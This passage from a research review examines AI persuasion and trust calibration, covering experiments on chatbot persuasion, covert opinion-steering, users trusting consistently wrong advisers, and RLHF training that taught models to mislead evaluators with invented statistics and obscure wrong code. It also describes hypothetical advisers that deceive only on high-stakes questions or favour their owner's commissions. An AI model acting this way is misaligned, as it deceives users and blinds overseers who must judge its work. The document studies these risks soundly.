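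*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On this more hopeful view, a chatbot that persuades people with facts is doing what they should want a persuader to do. Simon and Altay suggest that models may be more persuasive when the evidence supports their claims, citing an experiment in which a chatbot reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in real conspiracies.

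But people can reject bad reasons only if they can recognise them. Participants in the 2026 study were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Checking 37 claims from a 14-minute conversation would take well over an hour at two minutes each. The frightened radio listener of 1938 had only one claim to check, and could do so by tuning to another station.

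In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford describes a pessimistic possibility in which each side uses AI to find, misrepresent or invent facts until facts lose their value. He doubts they will lose all of it, because "some corruption isn't complete corruption". That seems right, but even partial corruption would make it harder for people to judge whether a claim is true by the amount of evidence for it.

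More information isn't always the best tactic. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested chatbots that tried to get people to sign real British petitions. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, it found that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act.

### A persuader that is also a useful adviser

Unlike advertisements, chatbots help people with tasks such as filling in tax forms, and a company could use the trust its chatbot earns to influence users on other matters. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that such a persuader may not need to deceive anyone, because the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interest and show them the evidence. A very capable AI could be exceptionally good at finding actions that benefit both the user and whoever runs the AI.

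Users would have no reason to resist advice that helps them, but an adviser can still influence them by choosing which good options to mention. If ten savings accounts would suit a customer and a chatbot always recommends the one that pays the chatbot's owner a commission, everything it says can be true. The customer will be satisfied and so have little reason to become warier.

Earlier media also mixed persuasion with useful information. The Rwandan station RTLM won listeners partly by reporting the news quickly, and newspapers have long printed useful information next to their opinions. For now, chatbots may have less authority on politics than either. Simon and Altay cite a survey in which 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and information, and 7% used it for that purpose. Simon and Altay expect trust to grow as models become more accurate. Experiments that give people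 repeated AI advice could test whether they learn when to discount it. Mistaken trust would do the most damage among officials who rely on AI to make decisions for others.

### Which side learns faster?

Kokotajlo gives a reason to doubt that people will adapt to AI persuasion as they did to earlier propaganda. He argues that people defended themselves against that propaganda partly by learning to recognize it, and that they had time to do so because propagandists learned slowly from delayed and noisy feedback. AI persuasion tools could "learn constantly, from the entire population", so a trick that stops working on some people could be replaced before most others have heard of it.

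Hackenburg and colleagues demonstrated one form of this learning in the 2025 study. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind. For each response, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers didn't need to know why the chosen replies worked. For freely downloadable models, this method added the 2.3 points shown in the first table.

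Learning from past conversations doesn't always help so much. The same researchers also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, and the models became no more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found roughly the reverse with 835 Americans. Imitating persuasive arguments made a small model more persuasive, by 0.30 standard deviations, but further training on which of two arguments had worked better added nothing. Outside experiments, a chatbot also rarely gets feedback on whether it has changed a user's mind, let alone on how that user later votes.

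The fast-learning AI that Kokotajlo describes is possible, but researchers have built only a limited version. There is better evidence that its audience learns slowly. Nobody has yet shown that people become harder for AI to persuade with experience, and the record on advertising suggests that any such change would take many years.

Models have become more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies of older models and found that the models were about as persuasive as people. Within about a year of its literature search, AI was beating world-champion debaters. Part of this change comes from better tests, because the older studies often tested single written messages.

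### A toy model of the race

A simple invented model shows why the speed of learning matters. Suppose that persuasion grows stronger by s points a year, and that defences always match what persuasion could do L years earlier. After t years, persuasion has gained s × t points and defences have gained s × (t − L). The gap between them is

s × t − s × (t − L) = s × L.

If persuasion gains 2 points a year and defences are three years behind, people are always 6 points short of full protection. In this model, society adapts as quickly as the threat grows but never closes the gap, so harm can continue even while society keeps adapting.

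The 2025 study's results imply two very different estimates of s. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, or about 5.5 points a year. The second estimate is based on the gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. If computing power grew tenfold every two years, an assumption made here for illustration, persuasion would gain only 0.8 points a year.

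| Basis for s | Points gained per year | Gap if defences lag 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 | 8 |
| Two versions of GPT-4o | 5.5 | 5.5 | 27.5 | 55 |

The gap for a five-year lag is either 4 points, which people might hardly notice, or 27.5 points, which would transform politics. The larger figures are hard to believe because they depend on an improvement measured over less than eight months continuing for years. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of only 15.9 points for even the most persuasive combination of model and methods in the 2025 study. The AI's lead in 2026 came from an effect of about 13 points, slightly above the 11.8 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, although the two studies used different issues and questions.

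This argument also assumes that AI will keep getting more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that put a hard limit on how far people can be persuaded. If AI reached such a limit, its rate of improvement, s, would fall to zero and defences would catch up L years later. Institutions might also shorten that lag, for instance by using AI to check a chatbot's claims as it makes them.

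### The sceptics' case

The toy model measures persuasion in conversations that people have already agreed to have. Sceptics argue that the main obstacle is getting people to engage at all. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, claim that demand limits the spread of misinformation much more than supply does. The internet already contains more falsehoods than anyone could read, yet most people see few of them because they get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. A small, very active group seeks out and consumes most of the misinformation. Producing more of it with AI won't increase the time people have to read it.

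They also argue that better-made falsehoods would have little effect. People see far more reliable news than misinformation, so AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news to give misinformation the advantage. Forgers could already have used Photoshop to make many fakes more convincing, but often they didn't.

Simon and Altay (2025) tested this scepticism against the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. They conclude that politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more than AI, although some commentators had predicted an AI disaster. Campaigns mostly used AI for routine work such as drafting emails, partly because staff didn't know how to do more with it. Simon and Altay also cite an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average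 of 754 political advertisements over eight months. The effects were minimal, because party loyalty and personal circumstances are hard to overcome.

This is a strong case against worrying about a flood of fake articles and images, but a weaker one against worrying about chatbots. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention in a footnote that AI might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, but in 2023 they set this aside as entirely speculative. The 2024 elections took place before researchers had shown that AI could beat expert persuaders, and before most campaigns had tried to use it for persuasion. Simon, Altay and Mercier also say that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies, so it may not apply where people have few independent sources of news.

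More recent sceptics accept that AI persuades well and ask why its effects are so hard to see outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no real-world evidence of AI persuasion, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals in the real world, but warns that researchers understand its persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. A lack of visible effects would rule out a dramatic shift in public opinion, but a shift of one or two points could easily go unnoticed.

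### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, provide the best evidence for the sceptics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

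| | Shift in attitudes | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points), even though 2,566 people completed the final survey.

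The covert campaign failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to make its case. After five weeks, only a third of the people it was supposed to influence had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site to prompt relevant conversations, but 40% of those people never encountered the subject. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

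Even the people who received the covert arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. They also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the comparison group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that argued more forcefully would probably persuade more users but be easier to catch.

Comparing 1 point with 21 points somewhat exaggerates the difference between covert and open persuasion, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some participants had last seen a covert argument weeks before the survey. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to argue covertly in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations, though this comparison wasn't randomised. The effects in the 2026 study of expert persuaders faded substantially over several months, so the 21-point effect would probably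 have shrunk too.

### What protects people

The experiment by Velez and colleagues is reassuring about one threat, a company quietly changing its chatbot's instructions to promote a policy, but it offers no evidence that people have learned to resist AI. People from the same group of users shifted their views by 21 points when a chatbot argued with them openly and at length. The others were protected mostly because they seldom talked about the subject and the chatbot had to be discreet when they did.

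That protection would weaken if people began to seek out such conversations. So far, people mostly don't discuss elections with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic for late September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. People who do raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

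Elections are an unusually hard target because a persuader has to move many people who already have loyalties, whereas a fraudster needs only a few victims. Someone who asks a chatbot about an investment or a medical treatment already wants a detailed answer, so the chatbot doesn't have to bring up the subject. The studies of elections and basic income don't measure how much influence a chatbot would have in that situation. They also don't test companion chatbots that people have confided in for years, or models trained specifically to persuade covertly.

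Velez and colleagues suggest a defence that doesn't require users to notice the persuasion. Covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers, so independent auditors could regularly ask the chatbot the same questions and look for changes. This could work well for a popular public chatbot. It would be much less useful against someone running a private model on a laptop, or against a chatbot that gives auditors balanced answers and tries to persuade only particular users.

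## Whether users learn when to trust an AI adviser

An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times, but a user usually asks once and then has to decide whether to believe the answer. Users can judge the argument itself, which requires knowing something about the subject, or they can judge the adviser by its track record, which requires finding out how its earlier advice turned out. People who ask a chatbot for help often can't do either.

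### When a convincing argument is evidence

A convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion only if the persuader succeeds more often with true claims than with false ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(convinced | true) ÷ P(convinced | false)

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the user hears the argument, and the posterior odds are the odds after the argument convinces them. P(convinced | true) is the chance that the argument convinces the user if the claim is true, and P(convinced | false) is the chance if the claim is false. Fallis's test for videos, described earlier, has the same structure.

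Suppose a chatbot convinces a user of 90% of the true claims it argues for and 30% of the false ones. The ratio of these success rates is 3, so a claim that started at even odds is 75% likely to be true once the chatbot has convinced the user of it. If the chatbot instead convinced the user of 90% of both true and false claims, the ratio would be 1, and the claim would still be only 50% likely to be true, however certain the user felt. The difference between the two success rates is the chatbot's truth advantage.

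An adviser's record affects the prior odds that its next claim is true. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, those odds are 9 to 1, and a user can reasonably believe the claim even when the chatbot's argument adds no evidence.

### Vigilance or learned helplessness

Sperber, Clément and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. People depend heavily on what others tell them, but speakers often gain by misleading their listeners. Listeners who believed everything would lose so much that they would be better off not listening.

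The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote that paper, develops the idea in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021). He argues that people evaluate what they hear carefully and tend to reject messages that clash with what they already believe. He thinks people are harder to influence than they should be, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that writers have greatly exaggerated human gullibility, but doubts that vigilance makes successful deception rare. That doubt seems fair, because a fraudster needs only a few victims.

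Vigilance may also work less well on chatbots. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts Mercier's conclusion for human speakers, because people who speak fluently and confidently damage their reputations over time if their confidence is misplaced. Chatbots can sound just as fluent and confident without that accountability, because developers train them towards what readers prefer. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus similarly compares how people judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem.

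A bad answer can damage an AI company's reputation, but only if someone discovers that it was bad, so users still need a way to identify bad answers.

Scott Alexander recommends a different defence in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and thought that Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky's case seemed obviously correct to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the replies to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks helped. Each made a seemingly overwhelming case, but their theories contradicted one another, so he knew that some of the arguments convincing him had to be wrong.

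Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and he decided to believe the archaeology professors. He calls this policy "epistemic learned helplessness". If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, the ratio in the formula is 1 and the right response to an argument is to keep one's prior belief.

Alexander acknowledges that people who follow this policy keep even their false beliefs. In some communities, for example, they would reject the claim that astrology doesn't work because it sounds strange. If everyone followed the policy, nobody would discover that a basic and unquestioned belief was wrong. The policy protects people from being talked out of well-supported beliefs by a chatbot, but someone who asks which of two repairs will fix a leaking pipe may have no belief to fall back on.

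Mercier and Alexander agree that most people resist strange ideas, but they disagree about how well people judge arguments. If Mercier is right, good arguments should convince people noticeably more often than bad ones. Alexander expects little or no difference in fields people don't know well.

### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested both ways of deciding whom to trust. In four preregistered experiments, participants answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, each with two possible answers. The researchers chose questions that people find difficult, and participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

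Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers warned participants that the adviser might be wrong, but didn't tell them that it had been instructed to argue for a particular answer.

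Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback). The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the final conversation.

| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a question the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: a question the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
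| 3: the question the participant had most confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: the same kind of question | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: a question the participant was confident about, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: the same kind of question, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When people got feedback, they relied much more on an AI adviser that had been right, but without feedback the adviser's record made no detectable difference. People without feedback couldn't tell when advice was bad. There is no reason to think they preferred bad advice, because the always-wrong adviser's 10-point lead in Experiment 3 is not statistically significant.

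In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, participants who received no feedback relied on the adviser almost as much as those who had seen it get everything right. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and trust the adviser more as it proved reliable, but they concluded that trust starts high and falls when people see mistakes. Experiment 3 fits this conclusion less well, because participants who had seen the adviser get everything right followed it more often (67%) than those who received no feedback (38% and 48%).

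Among participants who received no feedback in Experiment 2, the always-right adviser persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first four conversations, while the always-wrong adviser persuaded 53%. These participants also rated the always-right adviser as making fewer mistakes. Yet by the final conversation they followed both advisers equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

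### Why a consistently wrong adviser still won

In Experiment 1, 61% of participants accepted the adviser's fifth answer after seeing it get all four previous answers wrong. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the final question was the one they had felt least sure about, with an average confidence of only 21%. Jones and colleagues assume that a person with confidence c would switch answers by chance (1 − c) ÷ 2 of the time, which comes to about 40% here. Acceptance was therefore roughly 20 points higher than chance would explain.

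Feedback protected people better when they were surer of their answers. Among participants in Experiment 1 who disagreed with the always-wrong adviser, the adviser's success rate fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Those conversations were about questions the participants had answered confidently. In Experiment 3, the adviser's success rate in the final conversation was 21%, not significantly above chance.

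Low confidence doesn't explain everything. Participants in Experiment 1 rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but many followed it anyway. Jones and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's explanations distracted people from its record. In Experiment 3, some participants got a one-line hint naming an answer instead of a conversation. After feedback that the hints had always been wrong, only 6% followed the last one.

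The feedback showed people when an answer was wrong but not why, and they also couldn't tell whether the adviser was mistaken or misleading them on purpose. They rated both explanations on a seven-point scale, and the averages for the always-wrong adviser were almost the same, at 5.7 for honest error and 5.9 for deliberate deception.

They did have some evidence of intent. An adviser that guessed between two answers would get four in a row wrong only one time in 16, while an adviser told to mislead would do so every time. But many people get these questions wrong, so an honest adviser could have shared their misconceptions. Outside the laboratory, a user who attributes a chatbot's wrong answers about physics to honest error may avoid its advice on physics but still trust it about which product to buy, where its maker may have more reason to mislead.

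### An honest record can hide one lie

In Experiment 3, 67% of participants gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% confident in when their adviser, which had a perfect record until then, argued against it in the last conversation. This is in some ways more worrying than the 61%.

The participants were probably right to defer, given what they knew. A common rule of thumb, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of another success after s successes in n attempts at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After four correct answers out of four, that is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. People in these experiments were also overconfident, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Feedback had just shown the participants that two of their other confident answers were mistaken.

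Even a user whose trust matches an adviser's track record has little protection if the adviser deceives only when the stakes are high. Barnes's imagined assistant, which is reliable on everything its users can check, would work this way.

### People and chatbots as advisers

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either another participant or GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model. The researchers didn't tell people which they had. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65%. Among those who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, before the adviser had any track record, the AI persuaded 83% and the humans persuaded 50%.

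The human advisers were ordinary members of the public arguing for answers that the researchers had assigned to them, often without understanding the subject, so this doesn't show that people trust machines more than experts. Even when their answer was correct, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One said that helium "makes it defy gravity". People give an adviser like that little credit for being right, which may be why a good record helped the AI but made no significant difference for the humans.

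The experiments have other limits. Each participant had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing extra for correct answers. The researchers measured beliefs immediately afterwards and used only one model in each experiment. Experiments 1 and 2 used questions that people were unsure about, which made persuasion easier, but the effect of feedback also appeared in Experiment 3, where people were confident. All the participants who went without feedback were students at one American university.

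The advisers' records were also unusually easy to tell apart. Real chatbots are neither always right nor always wrong, and small differences in their reliability are hard to notice. Suppose one chatbot is right 95% of the time and another 90%, and a user checks 20 answers from each. The better one will make two or more mistakes about a quarter of the time, and the worse one will make none about one time in eight. Even a user who finds out whether each answer was right could easily prefer the chatbot that makes twice as many mistakes on average.

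### Do true claims win more often?

In the final conversations of Experiment 1, the adviser persuaded 76% of participants when it argued for the correct answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one. The ratio of these rates is about 0.93, so a claim that started at even odds would be about 48% likely to be true after the adviser had convinced someone of it. This suggests that being convinced gave participants almost no information about whether the adviser was right. The difference between the rates is not statistically significant, so it does not show that falsehoods are more persuasive.

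The table makes the same calculation for other conversations in which the participant began by disagreeing.

| Conversations | Convinced when the adviser argued for the truth | Convinced when it argued for a falsehood | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, final, Experiment 1 | 76% | 82% | 0.93 | 48% |
| AI, final, Experiments 1, 2 and 4 together | 81% | 78% | 1.04 | 51% |
| AI, first, all experiments | 82% | 60% | 1.37 | 58% |
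| AI, final, Experiment 4 | 78% | 63% | 1.24 | 55% |
| Human, final, Experiment 4 | 65% | 33% | 1.97 | 66% |

People's confidence in their own answers matters most. First conversations were about questions that participants had answered confidently, while two of the three sets of final conversations were about questions they were unsure of. Jones and colleagues estimate that the truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their own answer and 17 points for people 90% confident. Nearly all of this came from people who were confidently right and would not change their minds.

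Mercier and Alexander may therefore both be right, about different people. People who know something about a question can often resist a bad argument, as Mercier expects. But people mostly ask for advice when they lack that knowledge, and people without it are about as easy to lead away from the truth as towards it, which is Alexander's reason for ignoring arguments.

Discussion does seem to help. When the adviser gave only a one-line hint in Experiment 3, the truth had no advantage even among confident people. A conversation lets people ask questions, and some false positions are hard to defend. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, and the task is to say when it was half its final size, which is day nine. When the adviser had to argue for day five, it admitted the correct answer in 54% of conversations.

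AI advisers may be getting less likely to abandon a falsehood they were told to defend, as models follow instructions more faithfully. GPT-4.5 occasionally conceded, almost always when it was defending a falsehood. Excluding those conversations made truth's overall advantage slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had by then dropped the two puzzles with the most concessions, but GPT-4.5 had also conceded on the remaining ones.

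Human advisers found lying harder, and did worst when they had to argue for a false answer they had rejected, winning only 26% of those final conversations. Their discomfort or lack of good material may have made the other person suspicious. This fits the argument that vigilance relies on signs that human speakers give and chatbots don't. But the experiment was too small to establish that the truth advantage is larger for humans than for AI.

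Participants who described themselves as more expert in a subject got more questions right but were no harder to persuade, while those who said they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. The adviser's odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when its first message flattered the participant, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

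Users could borrow a test from Alexander's experience with the cranks. Before accepting a chatbot's argument, they can ask it to argue just as hard for the opposite conclusion. If both cases seem equally convincing, they have learned very little from the argument. The test is less useful if the chatbot has a hidden reason to make one case weak.

### Feedback doesn't show which answer is wrong

Even people who know how reliable an AI is in general may not know when to overrule it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make 20 predictions each. Some predicted whether a student would pass a class, and others whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time. Some also read its explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive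 or extremely persuasive. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but their decisions were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was correct than when it was wrong. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, which may explain why accuracy did not improve.

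About 73% of the participants did no better than if they had always followed the AI. Feedback could have taught them that the AI was fairly good, but not when it was wrong about a particular student. Overruling a fairly reliable adviser helps only if the user can spot its errors, and a fluent explanation seems to make them harder to spot.

### Longer use without a right answer

People use the same chatbot for months, and their trust may change in ways that five short conversations can't show. Longer studies so far suggest that familiarity raises trust even when users have little way to check the advice.

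*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a version that had access to their earlier conversations, some a version given their answers to a long questionnaire, and some an ordinary version. In all three groups, people rated the chatbot as more competent and useful each day, felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. Giving the chatbot more information about the user mostly made no difference to these trends.

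Over the five days, participants came to see the chatbot as more competent, but their ratings of how appropriate its responses were didn't change. They may have learned to ask better questions, or tried some of the advice between sessions and found that it worked. But nobody told them whether the advice was good, and for most relationship problems nobody could have. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questionnaire five times.

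After the five days, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or subject experts. Those who used the ordinary version or the one that remembered conversations had also become less comfortable asking other people than before the study. If that lasts, people could lose one of the few checks on personal advice, which is hearing what someone else thinks.

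Velez and colleagues saw a similar rise in trust during four weeks of ordinary use, before their covert campaign about basic income began. Average trust in their chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, more than trust in AI generally did. The researchers paid people to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and researching economic data, so users had some chances to catch mistakes. The increase may have been reasonable, but no comparison group used a less accurate chatbot, so the figures don't show whether trust depended on accuracy.

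Researchers will be able to study changes in trust and opinion over a month using *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of 3,080 conversations. In the spring of 2025, 770 Italian adults each talked to one of four language models once a week for four weeks. Each participant kept to one topic: climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. They rated their trust in language models before each conversation, and afterwards they rated how far their opinion had changed.

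The Talk2AI data have two drawbacks for studying calibration. Carrillo and colleagues didn't vary how accurate the models were, so the data can show whether trust grew but not whether it depended on accuracy. Also, only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, and those who distrusted the chatbot may have been more likely to quit.

Without feedback, people may judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with a chatbot that took one side. Participants rated it more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it shared their opinion.

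Judging an adviser by how often it agrees with you can be sensible, but only if you are usually right yourself. Suppose a user gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and that the user and the adviser make their mistakes independently. An adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with the user on 74% of the questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%, so agreement is a clue to quality. If the user gets only half the questions right, both advisers will agree with the user half the time, so the user can't tell from agreement which adviser is better.

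Jones and colleagues set up their experiments in this second way. The adviser agreed with each participant on half of the first four questions, however accurate it was, and participants had been wrong about half of them. This may be one reason why participants learned nothing without feedback, although some earlier studies of human advisers found that people could learn without it. Ordinary users know more about many subjects than these participants knew about the questions, so they might do better. But a chatbot that learns to agree with its users would earn their trust by agreeing, without being accurate, and Eder and colleagues describe such learning as a known result of common training methods.

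### Recognising that the adviser is an AI

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues found that participants often mistook a human adviser for an AI, which casts doubt on the hope that users will protect themselves by recognising AI-made content. When asked at the end whether their adviser had been an AI, 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 said yes, but so did 53% of those who had talked to a person.

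Participants had some ability to tell AI advisers from human ones, but they were also strongly inclined to answer "AI". Their d′, a measure of detection ability that is zero at chance, was about 1.5. Their "human" answers were more reliable than their "AI" answers. If half of all advisers were AI, 89% of "human" answers would be correct, compared with 64% of "AI" answers.

They may also have relied on the length of GPT-5's messages, which were about four times as long as the human advisers' but arrived just as quickly. A developer who wanted the chatbot to pass for a person could remove this clue by telling it to write less. AI images may lack such a clue, and the German newspaper readers described earlier did barely better than guessing when they tried to pick them out.

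Recognising an AI also doesn't tell people whether it is right. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded most participants even though nearly all of them knew or suspected that it was an AI. Similarly, written arguments were about as persuasive with an AI label as without one. Recognising an AI matters more when someone uses it to impersonate a friend or invent a crowd of supporters. People who ask a chatbot for advice already know it is a machine.

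### When users find out whether the advice was good

How well users can calibrate their trust therefore depends heavily on what they use AI for. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on real advice is often late, unclear or missing. The table sorts some everyday uses by when feedback arrives.

| When feedback arrives | Examples | What users can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | A spreadsheet formula, directions to a station, a maths exercise with an answer key | Usually a lot, although a formula can work today and fail on next month's figures |
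| Late | Investments, diets, career choices | Less, because many other things affect the result |
| Never | Disputed history, a quarrel with a friend, which policy is fairer | Almost nothing, because no result settles the question |

Late feedback can mislead people as well as slow their learning. Most people recover from a cold within a couple of weeks whatever they do, so a chatbot that recommends a useless remedy will seem right nearly every time. A job applicant who follows good advice and gets rejected may wrongly blame the chatbot. Learning from results like these requires comparing many cases, which a hospital or an employment agency can do more easily than a patient or an applicant.

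Users can also trust a chatbot on one kind of question because it was reliable on another. Someone whose chatbot fixes a spreadsheet every morning has good evidence that it is reliable with spreadsheets, but little evidence that it gives good advice on pensions, where mistakes may take decades to show, or on how to vote, where users may never agree on what counts as a mistake. They could test it on pensions by asking questions that a trusted source has already answered. On a question that no source can settle, the best they can do is check the facts the chatbot relies on and ask people who disagree with it.

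## Whether people who oversee AI can resist being persuaded by it

Some people check the output or conduct of AI systems as part of their job. Raters score a chatbot's answers during its training, doctors review a program's suggested diagnoses, and auditors decide whether a system is safe to release. These overseers should be harder to persuade than ordinary users, because they are trained, expect mistakes, and are paid to find them.

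Overseers often have to judge work they can't check, such as a long program or an answer about a report they have no time to read. The AI may also have learned what wins their approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to maximize those predicted ratings.

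Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and raters approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 65% of all answers. If training raises the model's accuracy to 70%, approval rises to 75%. If training instead makes the wrong answers so convincing that raters approve 60% of them, approval also rises to 75%. Developers who look only at the ratings can't tell which has happened.

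### When training rewards approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote. Evaluators on both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

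Paying people to rate every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes for human approval. For the passages, they used models trained on human ratings, either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

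| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, ratings of chatbot answers in general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their answers and made more mistakes in judging them. In the first row of the table, evaluators judged fewer than half of the trained model's answers correctly. They tried at least as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes on each passage and spent slightly longer on the programs. But the trained models argued for wrong answers more coherently, with invented statistics and selective quotations that evaluators found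 convincing. Their wrong programs were also harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

A later review of the code casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the model saw only the beginning of each passage during training, which in almost nine cases out of ten was too little to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When the reviewers repeated one of the two passage experiments with full passages, a newer model and other changes, accuracy rose above 70%, but they didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They found less severe problems in the programming task, and doubted that these explained most of the effect there.

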